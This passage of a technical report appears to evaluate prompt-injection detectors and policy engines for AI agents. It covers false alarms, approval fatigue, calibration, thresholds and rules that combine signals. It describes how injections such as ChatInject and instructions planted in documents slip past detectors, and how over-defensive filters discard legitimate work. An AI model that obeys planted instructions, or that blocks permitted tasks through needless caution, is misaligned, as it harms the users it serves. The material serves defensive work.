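LLaDA-Guard's perfect result on NotInject is not evidence that it can detect injections, because NotInject contains no attacks and a model that never flagged anything would get the same result. LLaDA-Guard also raises false alarms on some other harmless text that looks suspicious. PHTest is a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard wrongly flagged 12% of them, compared with 23% for WildGuard and 5% for Llama Guard 3.

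Shire and Kim tested over-defence on 872 harmless prompts that real people had written for public collections, chosen because they concern security, instructions or the behaviour of AI models. They also wrote 600 harmless prompts to resemble attacks as closely as possible. The DeBERTa detector flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless prompts, 31.4% of the public-collection prompts and 48.1% of those written to resemble attacks. Much of the problem comes from vocabulary. A simple list of suspicious phrases flagged 22.9% of the harmless security-related prompts, although it caught only 3.5% of attacks in the main test.

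Instruction-like phrasing led to more false alarms. Among the public prompts, the DeBERTa detector flagged 59.1% of those that used constructions such as "act as a" or "imagine you are", and 24.7% of the rest. Business email contains many instructions of other kinds, so an office assistant may have the same problem. However, Shire and Kim tested only single prompts in English and no tool outputs.

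A small amount of such text can dominate the alarms. If 5% of the office assistant's harmless outputs resembled the public prompts and the rest resembled the ordinary ones, the overall false-positive rate would be

0.95 × 1.2% + 0.05 × 31.4% ≈ 2.7%

That is about 54 false alarms a day, and more than half would come from the 5% that is security-related text. Without that text, there would be about 24.

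A stricter threshold removes few of these false alarms because the detector gives most of them high scores. In one training run, the DeBERTa detector scored 32.1% of the harmless security-related prompts at 0.9 or above and 62.8% at 0.1 or below. Shire and Kim tried every threshold for three kinds of detector, each trained five times, and found none that kept F1 at 0.95 or above while flagging at most 10% of the public prompts.

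More training data helped only with text that resembled it. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless examples in the style of their purpose-written prompts and retrained the DeBERTa detector. Its false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on purpose-written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on public ones. A developer who tested the retrained detector only on purpose-written prompts would have thought the problem was solved. Adding examples from the public collections might work better, but Shire and Kim did not try it. An operator could do the equivalent by training on the office's own false alarms.

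### Work lost to a filter

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the software responds to it. Many agent frameworks discard a flagged output, so the agent has to continue without it.

*SIEVE* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a filter, based on DeBERTa, with several other defences on AgentDojo. With DeepSeek-V3.1 as the agent's model and no attack present, the filter reduced the number of tasks completed from 87 of 97 (89.69%) to 52 (53.61%). It also reduced the average success rate of four styles of attack from 11.99% to 2.27%.

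If these figures held for the office assistant, it would complete about 72 fewer of its 200 daily tasks with the filter. With two injections a day, the filter would prevent about 0.19 successful attacks a day, or one every five days, so about 370 tasks would go unfinished for each attack prevented. The strongest of the four attack styles succeeded 41.31% of the time without the filter and 7.59% with it. If every injection were of that style, about 110 tasks would still go unfinished per attack prevented. An operator might accept that loss for an assistant that can empty the firm's bank account, but not for one that only sorts mail.

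Other filters reduce performance on clean tasks much less. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also used AgentDojo, with the small model Qwen3-4B. The agent completed 61.86% of clean tasks without a defence and 63.92% behind either PromptGuard or PIGuard, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance. With Llama 3.1 8B, the completion rate fell from 40.21% to 31.96% behind PromptGuard and to 35.05% behind PIGuard. A filter that doesn't hurt one agent's performance on clean tasks can therefore still hurt another's.

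PIGuard's result with Qwen3-4B seems to contradict Liu's finding that it would block 59.8% of AgentDojo's tasks. Blocking 58 of the 97 tasks would leave 39, but the agent completed 62. If both studies set up the detector the same way, the agent must have completed at least 23 of the tasks that Liu counts as blocked. This is probably because Liu treats any flag as the end of the task, whereas in He and colleagues' tests the agent could continue. For example, discarding the message "Password updated." does not undo the password change. Liu's measure suits a system that stops and waits for a person after each flag. It overstates the loss for a system that discards the flagged output and continues, so the operator of such a system has to run the agent to measure the loss.

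Correct alarms also lead to lost work. He and colleagues tested the same filters with injections present, including ChatInject, which imitates chat formatting to make planted text look like a message from the user or the system. They ran each attack on 420 combinations of user task and attacker goal. The table shows the results for ChatInject with Qwen3-4B.

| Defence | Attack success rate | User tasks completed under attack |
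|---|---|---|
| None | 46.19% | 31.90% |
| PromptGuard | 0.24% | 16.19% |
| PIGuard | 1.43% | 30.95% |
| Repeating the user's request after each output | 17.38% | 47.38% |
| Training the agent with PIPETTE | 1.43% | 58.10% |

PromptGuard stopped nearly every attack, but the agent behind it completed only 68 of the 420 user tasks, about half as many as the undefended agent. When an email contains both an injection and the invoice the assistant needs, discarding the email removes both. PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own method, trains the agent's model on a wide range of attacks so that it learns to ignore the planted instruction and still use the text around it. PIPETTE's high completion rate shows that the filter had discarded information needed for many of these tasks. However, only an operator who controls the model can retrain it, and the researchers had an obvious interest in their method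 doing well.

In an office with two injections a day, correct alarms can spoil only a few tasks, far fewer than false alarms do. But an attacker who wanted to disrupt the firm rather than steal from it could put a crude injection into a shared document that many tasks depend on. The filter would hide the document from the assistant every time. Removing only the flagged passage would limit the damage, if the software could find where the injection begins and ends.

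### Approval fatigue

Sending flagged calls to a person avoids discarding useful text, but it takes their time and attention. If each of the office assistant's 21 daily alarms led to one approval request, and each request took two minutes to check, the person would spend 42 minutes a day on them, or 35 minutes per true alarm. The greater worry is that someone who has approved 17 harmless requests in a row may approve the next without reading it.

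Research on browser warnings supports the concern, though people don't ignore every warning. *Alice in Warningland* (Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt, 2013) used data from over 25 million warnings shown in Chrome and Firefox. Chrome's users continued past about 70% of warnings about security certificates, but only about a quarter of warnings about malware and phishing. Certificate warnings often have an innocent cause, such as a badly configured site, so the difference fits the idea that people learn which alarms are usually false. It doesn't prove that idea, because the warnings also differed in design. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015) measured brain activity while people looked at repeated security warnings. Activity in visual areas dropped sharply at the second showing and kept falling. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better.

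There is less evidence from agents. The most direct figure is the vendor's report that users of a coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone is not enough to tell whether the users were paying attention. At a precision of 5.7%, a perfect reviewer for the office assistant would approve 94.3% of the flagged requests, because that many are harmless. A reviewer who approved 93% of them at random would have almost the same approval rate but would refuse only 7% of the attacks.

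The difference matters because the protection depends on both steps:

share of attacks stopped = recall × share of flagged attacks that the reviewer refuses

At 60% recall, the perfect reviewer stops 60% of attacks and the random one stops 4.2%. To tell them apart, an operator can add test requests that a careful reader would refuse, such as a payment to an account that doesn't match the invoice, and count how many the reviewer approves. The software must block these test payments even when the reviewer approves them.

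Benchmarks usually leave out user fatigue. The defence in SIEVE asks the user about uncertain actions, and it reached a clean utility of 87.63% and an attack success rate of 0.34% on AgentDojo. In those tests, a language model stood in for the user and saw only the user's original request. It could not grow tired or learn to expect harmless requests, so the results don't include the effect of fatigue. The model also lacked details that a real user might know, so an attentive person might have produced better results.

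Cutting false alarms reduces the reviewer's workload and gives them a reason to keep reading the requests. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the office assistant would raise about three alarms a day instead of 21, and more than one in three would be a real attack, so the reviewer would find one every day or so.

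## Calibrating scores and thresholds

To cut the office assistant's alarms from 21 a day to three, the operator needs a threshold at which the detector flags only 0.1% of harmless outputs. A threshold that gives this rate on a test set may give a different rate on the office's own mail. If the policy also treats the score as a probability, nine in ten outputs that score 0.9 have to be attacks. A detector can meet either requirement and fail the other, so the operator has to check them separately.

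### Measuring calibration

A reliability table sorts outputs into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share of attacks in it. The table below uses the invented test of 1,000 outputs from the opening section, with an assumed average score for each band.

| Score band | Outputs | Average score | Share that are attacks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 79 | 0.95 | 0.886 | 0.064 |
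| 0.5 to below 0.9 | 65 | 0.70 | 0.308 | 0.392 |
| Below 0.5 | 856 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.038 |

The scores are too high in every band. The gap is largest in the middle band, where the average score is 0.70 but fewer than one in three outputs are attacks.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number by averaging the gaps, with each band weighted by its share of the outputs:

ECE = Σ (outputs in band / all outputs) × |average score − share of attacks|

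Here it is 0.063, which seems small. The large gap in the middle band barely affects it because only 65 outputs fall there, but those are the outputs a policy might send to a person.

The Brier score uses individual outputs instead of bands. It is the average of (score − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless output. Lower values are better, and the Brier score would be 0.043 if every output had its band's average score.

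A detector can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Suppose a detector scores every output 0.1. One output in ten is an attack, so its ECE is zero, although it can't distinguish attacks from harmless outputs. Its Brier score is 0.09, about twice that of the detector in the table. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a detector is useful. A low Brier score also needs to be compared with that of a detector that gives every output the same score, because when one output in a thousand is an attack, scoring everything 0.001 gives a Brier score of about 0.001.

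### Repairing the scores

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, cite a 2017 finding by Chuan Guo and colleagues that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident, and that a simple correction after training often helps. This correction, temperature scaling, divides the classifier's raw number z by a constant T before turning it into a score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

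With T = 2, a z of 3 gives a score of 0.82 instead of 0.95. A T above 1 pulls every score toward 0.5, and a T below 1 pushes every score away. Neither would correct the scores in the table above, which are too high on both sides of 0.5.

Platt scaling adds a shift:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b)))

With a = 1 and b = −1.4, the three average scores become 0.82, 0.37 and 0.013, and the ECE falls from 0.063 to about 0.01.

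Isotonic regression, which assumes no formula, sorts the outputs by score, merges neighbouring groups until the share of attacks never falls as the score rises, and replaces each score with the share in its group. This can correct errors of any shape, but it can also fit chance patterns in the data. For example, if the ten highest-scoring outputs in a small sample all happen to be attacks, it gives every later output in that range a score of exactly 1.

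All three methods need labelled examples that the detector did not train on. Temperature scaling estimates one number and Platt scaling estimates two, so a few hundred examples may be enough if they include plenty of attacks. Isotonic regression usually needs a thousand or more. The office sees about two injections a day, so collecting 100 would take 50 days even if staff recognised every one. An operator therefore has to calibrate on a test set with a much higher proportion of attacks than real traffic, and then correct the scores for that difference.

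None of these adjustments ranks a lower-scoring output above a higher-scoring one, although isotonic regression can create ties. Temperature and Platt scaling make scores better match the actual probability of an attack, but they don't change the AUROC or the recall at a given false-positive rate, as long as the threshold shifts with the scores.

### Correcting for the base rate

A score that is calibrated on balanced data, where half the texts are attacks, is badly wrong in an office where one in a thousand is. The correction is simplest with odds, which are the probability of an attack divided by the probability of no attack:

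real odds = odds from the score × (real base odds / base odds in the calibration data)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The base odds of an attack are 1 in the balanced data and 1/999 in the office, so the odds for this output in the office are 9/999, a probability of about 0.9%. An output would need a score above 0.999 on the balanced scale to be more likely an attack than not.

Many datasets contain more attacks than harmless texts. In Akinrele and Gowda's training data, 504 of 694 prompts were attacks. A calibrated score of 0.9 from data with that mix would correspond to about a 0.3% probability of an attack in the office.

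The formula corrects only for how common attacks and harmless texts are, so it assumes that both kinds of text in the office resemble those in the calibration data. The operator also has to estimate the real base rate. If injections are ten times rarer than estimated, the corrected probability is about ten times too high.

A policy that only compares the score with a threshold can skip the correction, because the correction shifts every score in the same direction and keeps their order. A policy that multiplies the score by a loss needs the corrected probability. If an email leads to a payment of €1,200, a probability of 0.9 gives an expected loss of €1,080, while the corrected probability of about 0.009 gives about €11.

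### Numbers attached to verdicts

Some scores look like probabilities but are labels that a developer turned into numbers. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, describe a security design for agents in which a rule engine first gives each tool call a fixed score, such as 0.95 for deleting a database. Calls below 0.3 go ahead, and the engine blocks calls at 0.7 or above. A language model judges the calls in between, and the software converts its one-word answer into a number:

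| Verdict | Assigned score | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.15 | The call runs |
| UNCERTAIN | 0.55 | A further check |
| UNSAFE | 0.85 | The software blocks the call |

The further check asks whether the call came from the user's intent or from an injection, and its two answers become 0.2 and 0.9.

In SafeHarness, the judge's one-word verdict determines what happens, so the score attached to it does little harm. It becomes a problem when another policy uses the score. If an operator raised that policy's blocking threshold from 0.7 to 0.8 to reduce false alarms, the policy would treat the judge's verdicts exactly as before, because no verdict has a score between those values. Raising the threshold to 0.86 would let every UNSAFE call through.

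The numbers also don't measure how often a verdict is right. Suppose the judge answers UNSAFE for 80% of attacks and 2% of harmless calls, and one call in a thousand is an attack. Only about 4% of the calls judged UNSAFE would then be attacks, so a policy that treated 0.85 as the probability of an attack would overstate the risk about twentyfold. An operator can estimate the probability for each verdict by labelling a sample of past calls and calculating what share of those with that verdict were attacks. Until then, passing the word itself to the policy engine is safer.

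### Good ranking without good detection

Even a well-calibrated detector may have no threshold that suits the policy. Akinrele and Gowda trained several kinds of classifier and measured their recall at fixed false-positive rates on four kinds of test data. The table gives their results for DeBERTa, averaged over three training runs.

| Test data | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | At 5% | At 10% |
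|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 0.986 | 74.4% | 94.5% | 97.2% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 0.854 | 33.7% | 52.2% | 58.5% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with trigger words | 0.878 | 35.2% | 60.0% | 64.3% |
| A larger public set of injections | 0.815 | 9.8% | 29.3% | 45.4% |

The second and fourth rows differ by 0.04 in AUROC, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate is more than three times as high in the second. On the trigger-word data, a simple word-count classifier had a higher AUROC (0.923) than DeBERTa but caught only 23.2% of attacks at the 1% rate. DeBERTa caught more, but its figure varied widely between training runs, so its lead is uncertain. The first row's 1% figure is also uncertain, because each of those test sets had only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm is 2.5% of them.

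Akinrele and Gowda used ProtectAI's v2 classifier as published. On the trigger-word data, it caught no attacks at the 1% rate and 0.3% of them at the 5% rate. On the larger set of injections, it caught 33.3% at the 5% rate, more than DeBERTa did.

Recall in the table is low because some harmless prompts score higher than most of the attacks. Akinrele and Gowda suspect poor calibration, which they did not measure, but it can't explain these figures. They set the threshold for each false-positive rate on the test data itself, so temperature scaling would move the scores and thresholds together and leave recall unchanged. Improving recall at those rates takes a better detector or different input.

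*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme case. It tests jailbreak detectors, so its results apply only indirectly to injection classifiers. One detector, MTK, compares a prompt's internal representation in the model with stored examples of harmless and malicious prompts. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA, a family of jailbreaks that add an optimised suffix to the request. With the threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate, however, it detected only 11.4% of these jailbreaks.

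The two figures are compatible because nearly all the SAA prompts had similar scores. They ranked above about 93% of harmless prompts, which gives a high AUROC, but most fell just short of the top 5%. Raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% increased detection from 11.4% to 100%. A small error in placing the threshold can therefore make a detector miss most of a family of attacks.

At a 1% false-positive rate, none of the detectors that read the model's internals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average across twelve jailbreak families, although one had an average AUROC of 0.962.

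### Thresholds chosen on one kind of text

Tehabsim and colleagues also tested whether a threshold keeps its false-positive rate when the harmless prompts change. They ran five detectors on each of four chat models. For each of the 20 combinations, they used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, to set a threshold that would flag 5% of harmless prompts. They then applied the thresholds to prompts that people had typed to chatbots, taken from WildChat and ToxicChat. On WildChat, 19 of the 20 combinations flagged more than 5% of harmless prompts. On ToxicChat, the MTK detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

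With a threshold based on only 200 prompts, the true share of harmless prompts flagged could reach about 9% by chance alone. Most combinations exceeded 9%, though one was over the limit by only 0.2 percentage points. When the researchers set MTK's threshold on equally few ToxicChat prompts, it flagged fewer harmless prompts than with the Dolly threshold, so the small sample isn't the main cause of the excess. Thresholds also carried over better between the two collections of real prompts than from Dolly to either.

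Correcting a threshold that produces too many false alarms also lowers detection. A simple classifier that reads the internal state of the Vicuna model caught 76.5% of jailbreaks with a threshold set on curated prompts from Dolly. But it also flagged 16.4% of harmless ToxicChat prompts, a problem the Dolly prompts had not revealed. With a threshold set on ToxicChat, it caught 40.3% of jailbreaks.

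### Five tests with frozen thresholds

Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, ran a similar experiment on the injection detectors ProtectAI v2 and Prompt Guard 2 (both sizes). Biswas set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the 399 harmless prompts in a public collection, then kept it fixed for five test sets. The first set is that collection. Two others contain short emails and tables with an instruction added at the end. In one, the instruction inserts a scam or misinformation. In the other, the instruction is harmless in itself but changes how the model answers, for example by making it translate its reply or encode it in base64. The remaining two sets contain jailbreaks and the harmless trigger-word prompts from NotInject.

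| Test set | ProtectAI v2: missed | Flagged | Prompt Guard 2, large: missed | Flagged | Prompt Guard 2, small: missed | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompts | 54.8% | 1.0% | 53.2% | 1.0% | 83.7% | 1.0% |
| Documents, harmful instruction | 65.0% | 39.7% | 21.7% | 14.5% | 90.0% | 2.7% |
| Documents, behaviour change | 69.3% | 39.7% | 69.3% | 14.5% | 96.7% | 2.7% |
| Jailbreaks | 13.6% | 1.3% | 1.0% | 16.6% | 8.3% | 19.6% |
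| Trigger words | – | 46.0% | – | 19.2% | – | 13.0% |

"Missed" is the share of attacks that score below the threshold, and "flagged" is the share of harmless texts that score above it. Misses range from 1% to 97%. The large Prompt Guard 2 missed over half of the direct attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, although Meta had reported that it caught 97.5% of attacks at the same rate on its own test set. The false-positive rate can also differ from the intended one. ProtectAI v2 flagged about 40% of harmless documents at a threshold meant to flag 1%.

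Biswas also measured how confident each detector was when it missed an attack, using the average of one minus the score over the missed attacks. This figure was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every detector and test set with at least ten misses. Part of the result follows from the low thresholds. The threshold for the large Prompt Guard 2 is 0.004, so every attack it misses scores below 0.004 and looks near-certain to be safe. Biswas acknowledges this, and reports that the missed attacks also scored well below the thresholds on average.

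These low scores are a problem for any policy that sends calls with middling scores to a person for review. If an engine escalates only calls scoring between 0.3 and 0.7, the missed attacks would never reach a reviewer, because the detector scores them like ordinary text.

To find out whether the missed attacks were real threats, Biswas asked two small Qwen models to summarise the documents. The injections worked 41% of the time on one model and 43% on the other. Those the detectors had missed worked about as often as those they had caught, within the uncertainty of the test. The two larger detectors had missed between 53% and 68% of the successful attacks.

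### How a low pooled error hides missed attacks

On documents with a harmful instruction, the large Prompt Guard 2 had an expected calibration error of 0.062, which would probably pass an audit. When Biswas calculated the error for the attacks alone, it was 0.907.

The test set had 60 attacks and 778 harmless documents, so 93% of it was harmless. The detector correctly scored almost all the harmless documents near zero. It also scored most of the attacks near zero, but these raised the share of attacks in that low band by only a few percentage points. A detector that scored every document exactly zero would have an error of 60 / 838, or 0.072, barely higher than the real detector's.

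Biswas proves that if a detector gives near-zero scores to m attacks among N texts, those misses add at most m / N to the pooled error. In the office, where two outputs in 2,000 are attacks, a detector that scored everything zero would catch no attacks but have a pooled error of only 0.001.

For the attacks alone, the error is one minus their average score, so an error of 0.907 means their average score was 0.093. The invented detector in the reliability table has nearly the same pooled error, 0.063, but it gives attacks an average score of about 0.81.

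The attack-only figure measures how low attacks tend to score, but it isn't a fair test of calibration because any score below 1 for an attack counts as an error. If a detector gave every document in this test a score of 0.072, the true share of attacks, it would be perfectly calibrated and still have an attack-only error of 0.928. Similarly, the base-rate correction properly gives a suspicious email in the office a 0.9% probability of being an attack, but that would count as a large error if the email were one.

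A detector can also have decent recall despite a high attack-only error. At its threshold of 0.004, the large Prompt Guard 2 missed only 21.7% of these 60 attacks, though the low threshold also gave it a false-positive rate of 14.5%. At the more obvious threshold of 0.5, it would have missed more than 85% of the attacks, judging by their Brier score of 0.893. Its scores are useless as probabilities here, but they still rank most attacks above most harmless documents. An operator therefore needs to know the recall and false-positive rate at the threshold in use, which neither calibration figure provides.

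### Harmful wording and the surrounding document

Biswas then tested why the detectors miss so many instructions inside documents. The experiment varied whether the instruction was worded harmfully or only asked for a change of behaviour, and whether it stood alone or inside a harmless document. The table gives the average scores.

| Detector | Behaviour change, alone | In a document | Harmful, alone | In a document |
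|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2, large | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2, small | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

A detector built for indirect injections should score an instruction higher inside a document than alone, but none did so by a useful margin. Biswas concludes that the detectors react to harmful content rather than to planted instructions. That fits the large Prompt Guard 2, which scores harmful instructions much higher than harmless-sounding ones, both alone and inside a document. It fits ProtectAI v2 less well, since that detector scored the harmless-sounding instructions higher when they stood alone. ProtectAI v2's main weakness is that its score fell to about a seventh when a document surrounded the instruction.

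The extra length does not cause the drop. When Biswas surrounded the same instructions with 600 characters of text, ProtectAI v2 gave them an average score of 0.007 in an ordinary document and 0.600 in neutral padding. Truncation can't explain why the detectors missed planted instructions in the main test either, because all the documents containing them fitted within the detectors' 512-token limit. These results make it more plausible that ProtectAI's detector missed every attack in *LongPIBench* partly because ordinary text around an injection lowers its score.

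A test of the office assistant's detector has to place the instructions in real mail, because results on bare injection phrases would be weak evidence of how it handles an instruction in a supplier's email. The test should include polite requests as well as threats and scams. Biswas's documents had a median length of only 19 tokens and all came from one benchmark, so longer emails may give different scores.

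### When a new threshold helps

If a detector misses too many attacks, an operator can change its threshold, but this helps only if attacks and harmless texts score differently. Biswas reset each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the harmless documents. The large Prompt Guard 2 then missed 68.3% of the harmful instructions and 96.0% of the behaviour-change instructions. At its original threshold, it had missed only 21.7% of the harmful instructions, but it had also flagged 14.5% of the harmless documents. After the reset, ProtectAI v2 missed at least 98% of both kinds of instruction. Its scores for harmless documents were often as high as its scores for attacks, so no threshold could separate the two.

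Biswas's language-model judge, Qwen2.5-7B, failed in a different way. Its score came from its "yes" and "no" probabilities. With a threshold frozen on direct prompts, the judge missed 80.5% of the behaviour-change instructions. But its AUROC was 0.909 and it flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents, so the operator could lower the threshold to catch more attacks and still flag under 1% of them. The SAA jailbreaks show that the operator can't work out how many more attacks this would catch from the AUROC alone.

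The judge needs a threshold set on documents, which takes an afternoon with suitable data. The encoders need to be retrained on injections inside documents, or replaced. Plotting the scores of attacks and harmless texts side by side shows whether a detector needs a new threshold or has to be retrained or replaced.

### Learning from the office's own traffic

Since thresholds carry over poorly, an operator should set them on the outputs that the agent reads. It is safest to start by running the detector for a few weeks without letting it block anything. The policy engine records the decision it would have made and allows the call unless a fixed rule, such as the supplier list, blocks it. For each decision, the log should contain the exact text that the detector scored, the raw score, the tool, the versions of the detector and the agent's model, and what happened next. This log holds whole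 emails and payment details, so it needs as much protection as the mailboxes.

Staff then label a sample. The label has to match the event that the score refers to. For an injection classifier, that event is whether the text contained planted instructions, and for an action judge, it is whether the user wanted the call. If staff label only the flagged outputs, they can calculate precision but not recall, because the missed attacks are all among the outputs that passed.

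Sampling the allowed outputs is necessary, but it finds few attacks. Suppose the office logs 40,000 outputs in 20 days, with these results:

| Score | Outputs | Labelled | Attacks found | Estimated attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 424 | 424 | 24 | 24 |
| Just below the threshold | 2,000 | 500 | 2 | 8 |
| The rest | 37,576 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 to 113 |

Staff labelled a quarter of the middle group, so each attack they found there counts as four. They found none in the last group, but the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of attacks there is 0.3%, or 113 attacks. Recall could therefore be from 17% to 75%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the middle group.

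The operator can narrow this range by planting known injections in copies of real outputs and running the detector on the copies, away from the live agent. These tests measure recall only for the kinds of attack that somebody thought to write, so the operator still needs the random sample, which can turn up other kinds.

Harmless outputs are plentiful, so the false-positive rate is easier to measure. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of no false alarms in n independent harmless outputs would be 0.999^n, which falls below 5% at about 3,000 outputs. Zero false alarms in 3,000 outputs therefore gives 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%. Reaching the same confidence takes about 4,700 outputs if there is one false alarm, and about 6,300 if there are two. Each of Biswas's thresholds depends on the four highest-scoring of 399 prompts, so its true false-positive rate could be from about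 0.3% to 2.6%, even on new prompts of the same kind.

The office assistant reads 3,000 outputs in a day and a half, but many are near copies, so a sample spread over several weeks and many senders is more useful than a larger one from a single busy day. Choosing the threshold on the earlier weeks and checking it on the later ones also helps, especially after trying several detectors or input formats, since one of them may have done well on the first sample by luck.

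A tool needs its own threshold if its outputs score differently from those of other tools. A single threshold for emails, web pages and payment records could produce almost all its false alarms on one of them and miss most attacks in another. Setting a separate threshold requires data from that tool, though, and a tool that returns 50 outputs a day takes 60 days to supply 3,000. Until enough data is available, the operator can group the tool with others that return similar text, or use fixed rules instead of the detector for decisions about that tool.

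A threshold remains valid only for the detector and the text it was set on. Tehabsim and colleagues repeatedly replaced MTK's stored examples with a new random sample, resetting the threshold each time. With the Mistral model, detection of the same SAA prompts ranged from 0% to 100%. With Llama 3, adding SAA-like examples raised detection of that family from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. An update that improves a detector against one attack can weaken it against others, and an operator who tests only the attack that prompted the update won't notice.

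Before switching to a new detector, or to a tool with a new output format, the operator can run the stored, labelled outputs and the planted tests through the new version and compare the results. A new agent model also requires a new period of logging, because it may choose different tools and read different pages. Between changes, a weekly count of flags per tool shows whether harmless traffic has shifted. If flags on calendar entries triple after a software update, the cause is probably the format. A fall in flags is harder to interpret, because it could mean fewer attacks, better-disguised attacks or a scanner that has stopped running. Running the planted tests every week shows whether the scanner is still running and whether its recall has dropped on the attacks they contain.

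## Writing the rule that allows, asks or blocks

A calibrated score estimates how likely a text is to contain an injection. The policy engine still needs a rule that combines this estimate with the other evidence to decide whether to allow the agent's requested call, ask a person or block it. The rule must specify which outcomes a score can change, what happens when signals disagree, and how much risk justifies asking or blocking.

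### What a score may change

In the most cautious design, fixed rules set the starting outcome for each call, and a score can only make that outcome stricter. For example, a high injection score could mean that an allowed payment needs approval, but a low score could never release a payment that a fixed rule blocks.

Likelihood ratios explain why it makes sense to treat high and low scores differently. The ratio compares how often a result occurs with attacks and with harmless items:

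likelihood ratio = P(result | attack) / P(result | harmless)

For a classifier with 60% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 / 0.01 = 60, and the absence of a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 / 0.99 = 0.40. In the office, a flag raises the probability of an injection from 0.1% to 5.7%, but the absence of a flag lowers it only to 0.04%. If attacks are worded well enough that the classifier catches only 10% of them, the absence of a flag lowers the probability only to 0.09%.

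ClawSentry, a security monitor for coding agents, makes it harder for a language model to lower an action's risk level than to raise it (Wang, Wei and colleagues, *ClawSentry*, 2026). Fixed rules first assign each action a risk level, which the model can then raise freely. To lower it, the model needs a separate clearance that covers only the current action and its effect. The model cannot override the fixed rules' most serious findings.

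Strict rules also have a drawback, which is greatest when the agent has to change its plan as it works. IPIGuard builds a graph of tool calls from the user's request and restricts the agent to it. Liang and colleagues compared it with other defences, including ARGUS, which allows an action only if harmless evidence in what the agent reads supports it. They ran 320 attacks of eight types on AgentLure, a benchmark whose tasks require the agent to work out what to do from what it reads, with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the agent's model.

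| Defence | Clean utility | Attack success rate | Success rate of the most effective attack type |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 33.1% | 60.0% |
| IPIGuard | 42.5% | 2.8% | 10.0% |
| DRIFT | 82.5% | 6.6% | 15.0% |
| ARGUS | 90.0% | 9.7% | 20.0% |
| SIEVE | 97.5% | 5.9% | 17.5% |

IPIGuard let through the fewest attacks, 9 compared with SIEVE's 19, but agents using it completed fewer than half of the harmless tasks, and few offices would accept that. The team that built SIEVE ran the comparison, and AgentLure's tasks are unusually difficult for agents that follow fixed plans. IPIGuard would interfere much less with an agent that compiles the same report every night.

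### Taking the strictest result

The simplest way to combine signals is to give each one its own thresholds and apply the strictest outcome any of them triggers. The gate in LivePI works this way, so a block stands even if every other check passes. The operator's rules can add restrictions but can't override a block from the built-in rules.

Zhao and colleagues also wrote rules for combinations. A command that contacts the network may need only a review, but the gate blocks it if it is also obfuscated. The gate checks arguments as well as tool names, so reading a private key counts as access to secrets, not an ordinary file read. The gate stopped every attack in their test, but they had tailored some of its rules to those attacks.

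Each extra signal adds its own false alarms. Suppose the office combines three independent signals that each flag 1% of harmless outputs and catch 60%, 40% and 30% of attacks, respectively. The table shows how the result changes with the number of signals that must agree.

| Rule | Attacks caught | Harmless outputs flagged | False alarms a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal alone | 60% | 1% | 20 |
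| Any of the three | 83% | 3% | 59 |
| At least two of the three | 40% | 0.03% | 0.6 |

A policy can use both combined rules, asking a person when one signal fires and blocking the call when two do. Real signals usually overlap, so the results in the last column would be worse than shown for the two-signal rule and somewhat better for the any-signal rule.

### Multiplying likelihood ratios

Under the strictest-result rule, several moderately suspicious signs count no more than one. Likelihood ratios let them add up:

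odds of an attack = base odds × ratio 1 × ratio 2 × …

Suppose an injection causes one payment in a thousand, so the base odds are 1/999. For one payment, the classifier has flagged an email that the assistant read (ratio 60). The payment is also unusual, as are 50% of hijacked payments and 5% of harmless ones (ratio 10). The account number came from outside, as it does in every hijacked payment and half of the harmless ones (ratio 2). Multiplying the base odds by these three ratios gives odds of 1,200/999, or a probability of 55%, compared with 5.7% from the classifier's flag alone.

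The multiplication is valid only if the signals are independent, both among attacks and among harmless payments. Two classifiers trained on similar data are not independent. If each has a ratio of 60, the formula gives a 78% probability of an attack when both flag an email. But if the second always flags the same emails as the first, it adds no information, and the correct figure is still 5.7%.

Different kinds of signal can overlap too. A first payment to a new supplier is unusual and uses an account number from an outside email, both because the supplier is new. An operator can check for overlap by counting how often harmless payments set off both signals. If the classifier flags 1% of them and the anomaly score flags 5%, both would flag 0.05% if the signals were independent. If both flag 0.5% in the log, the formula overstates the pair's strength as evidence tenfold. The office has too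 few real attacks to measure the overlap among them, so the operator has to use planted ones.

ClawSentry avoids some of this double counting by taking a maximum. Its score is

base = w₁ × max(tool danger, target sensitivity, command danger) + w₂ × session history + w₃ × distrust of the agent

score = base × (1 + λ × injection evidence / 3)

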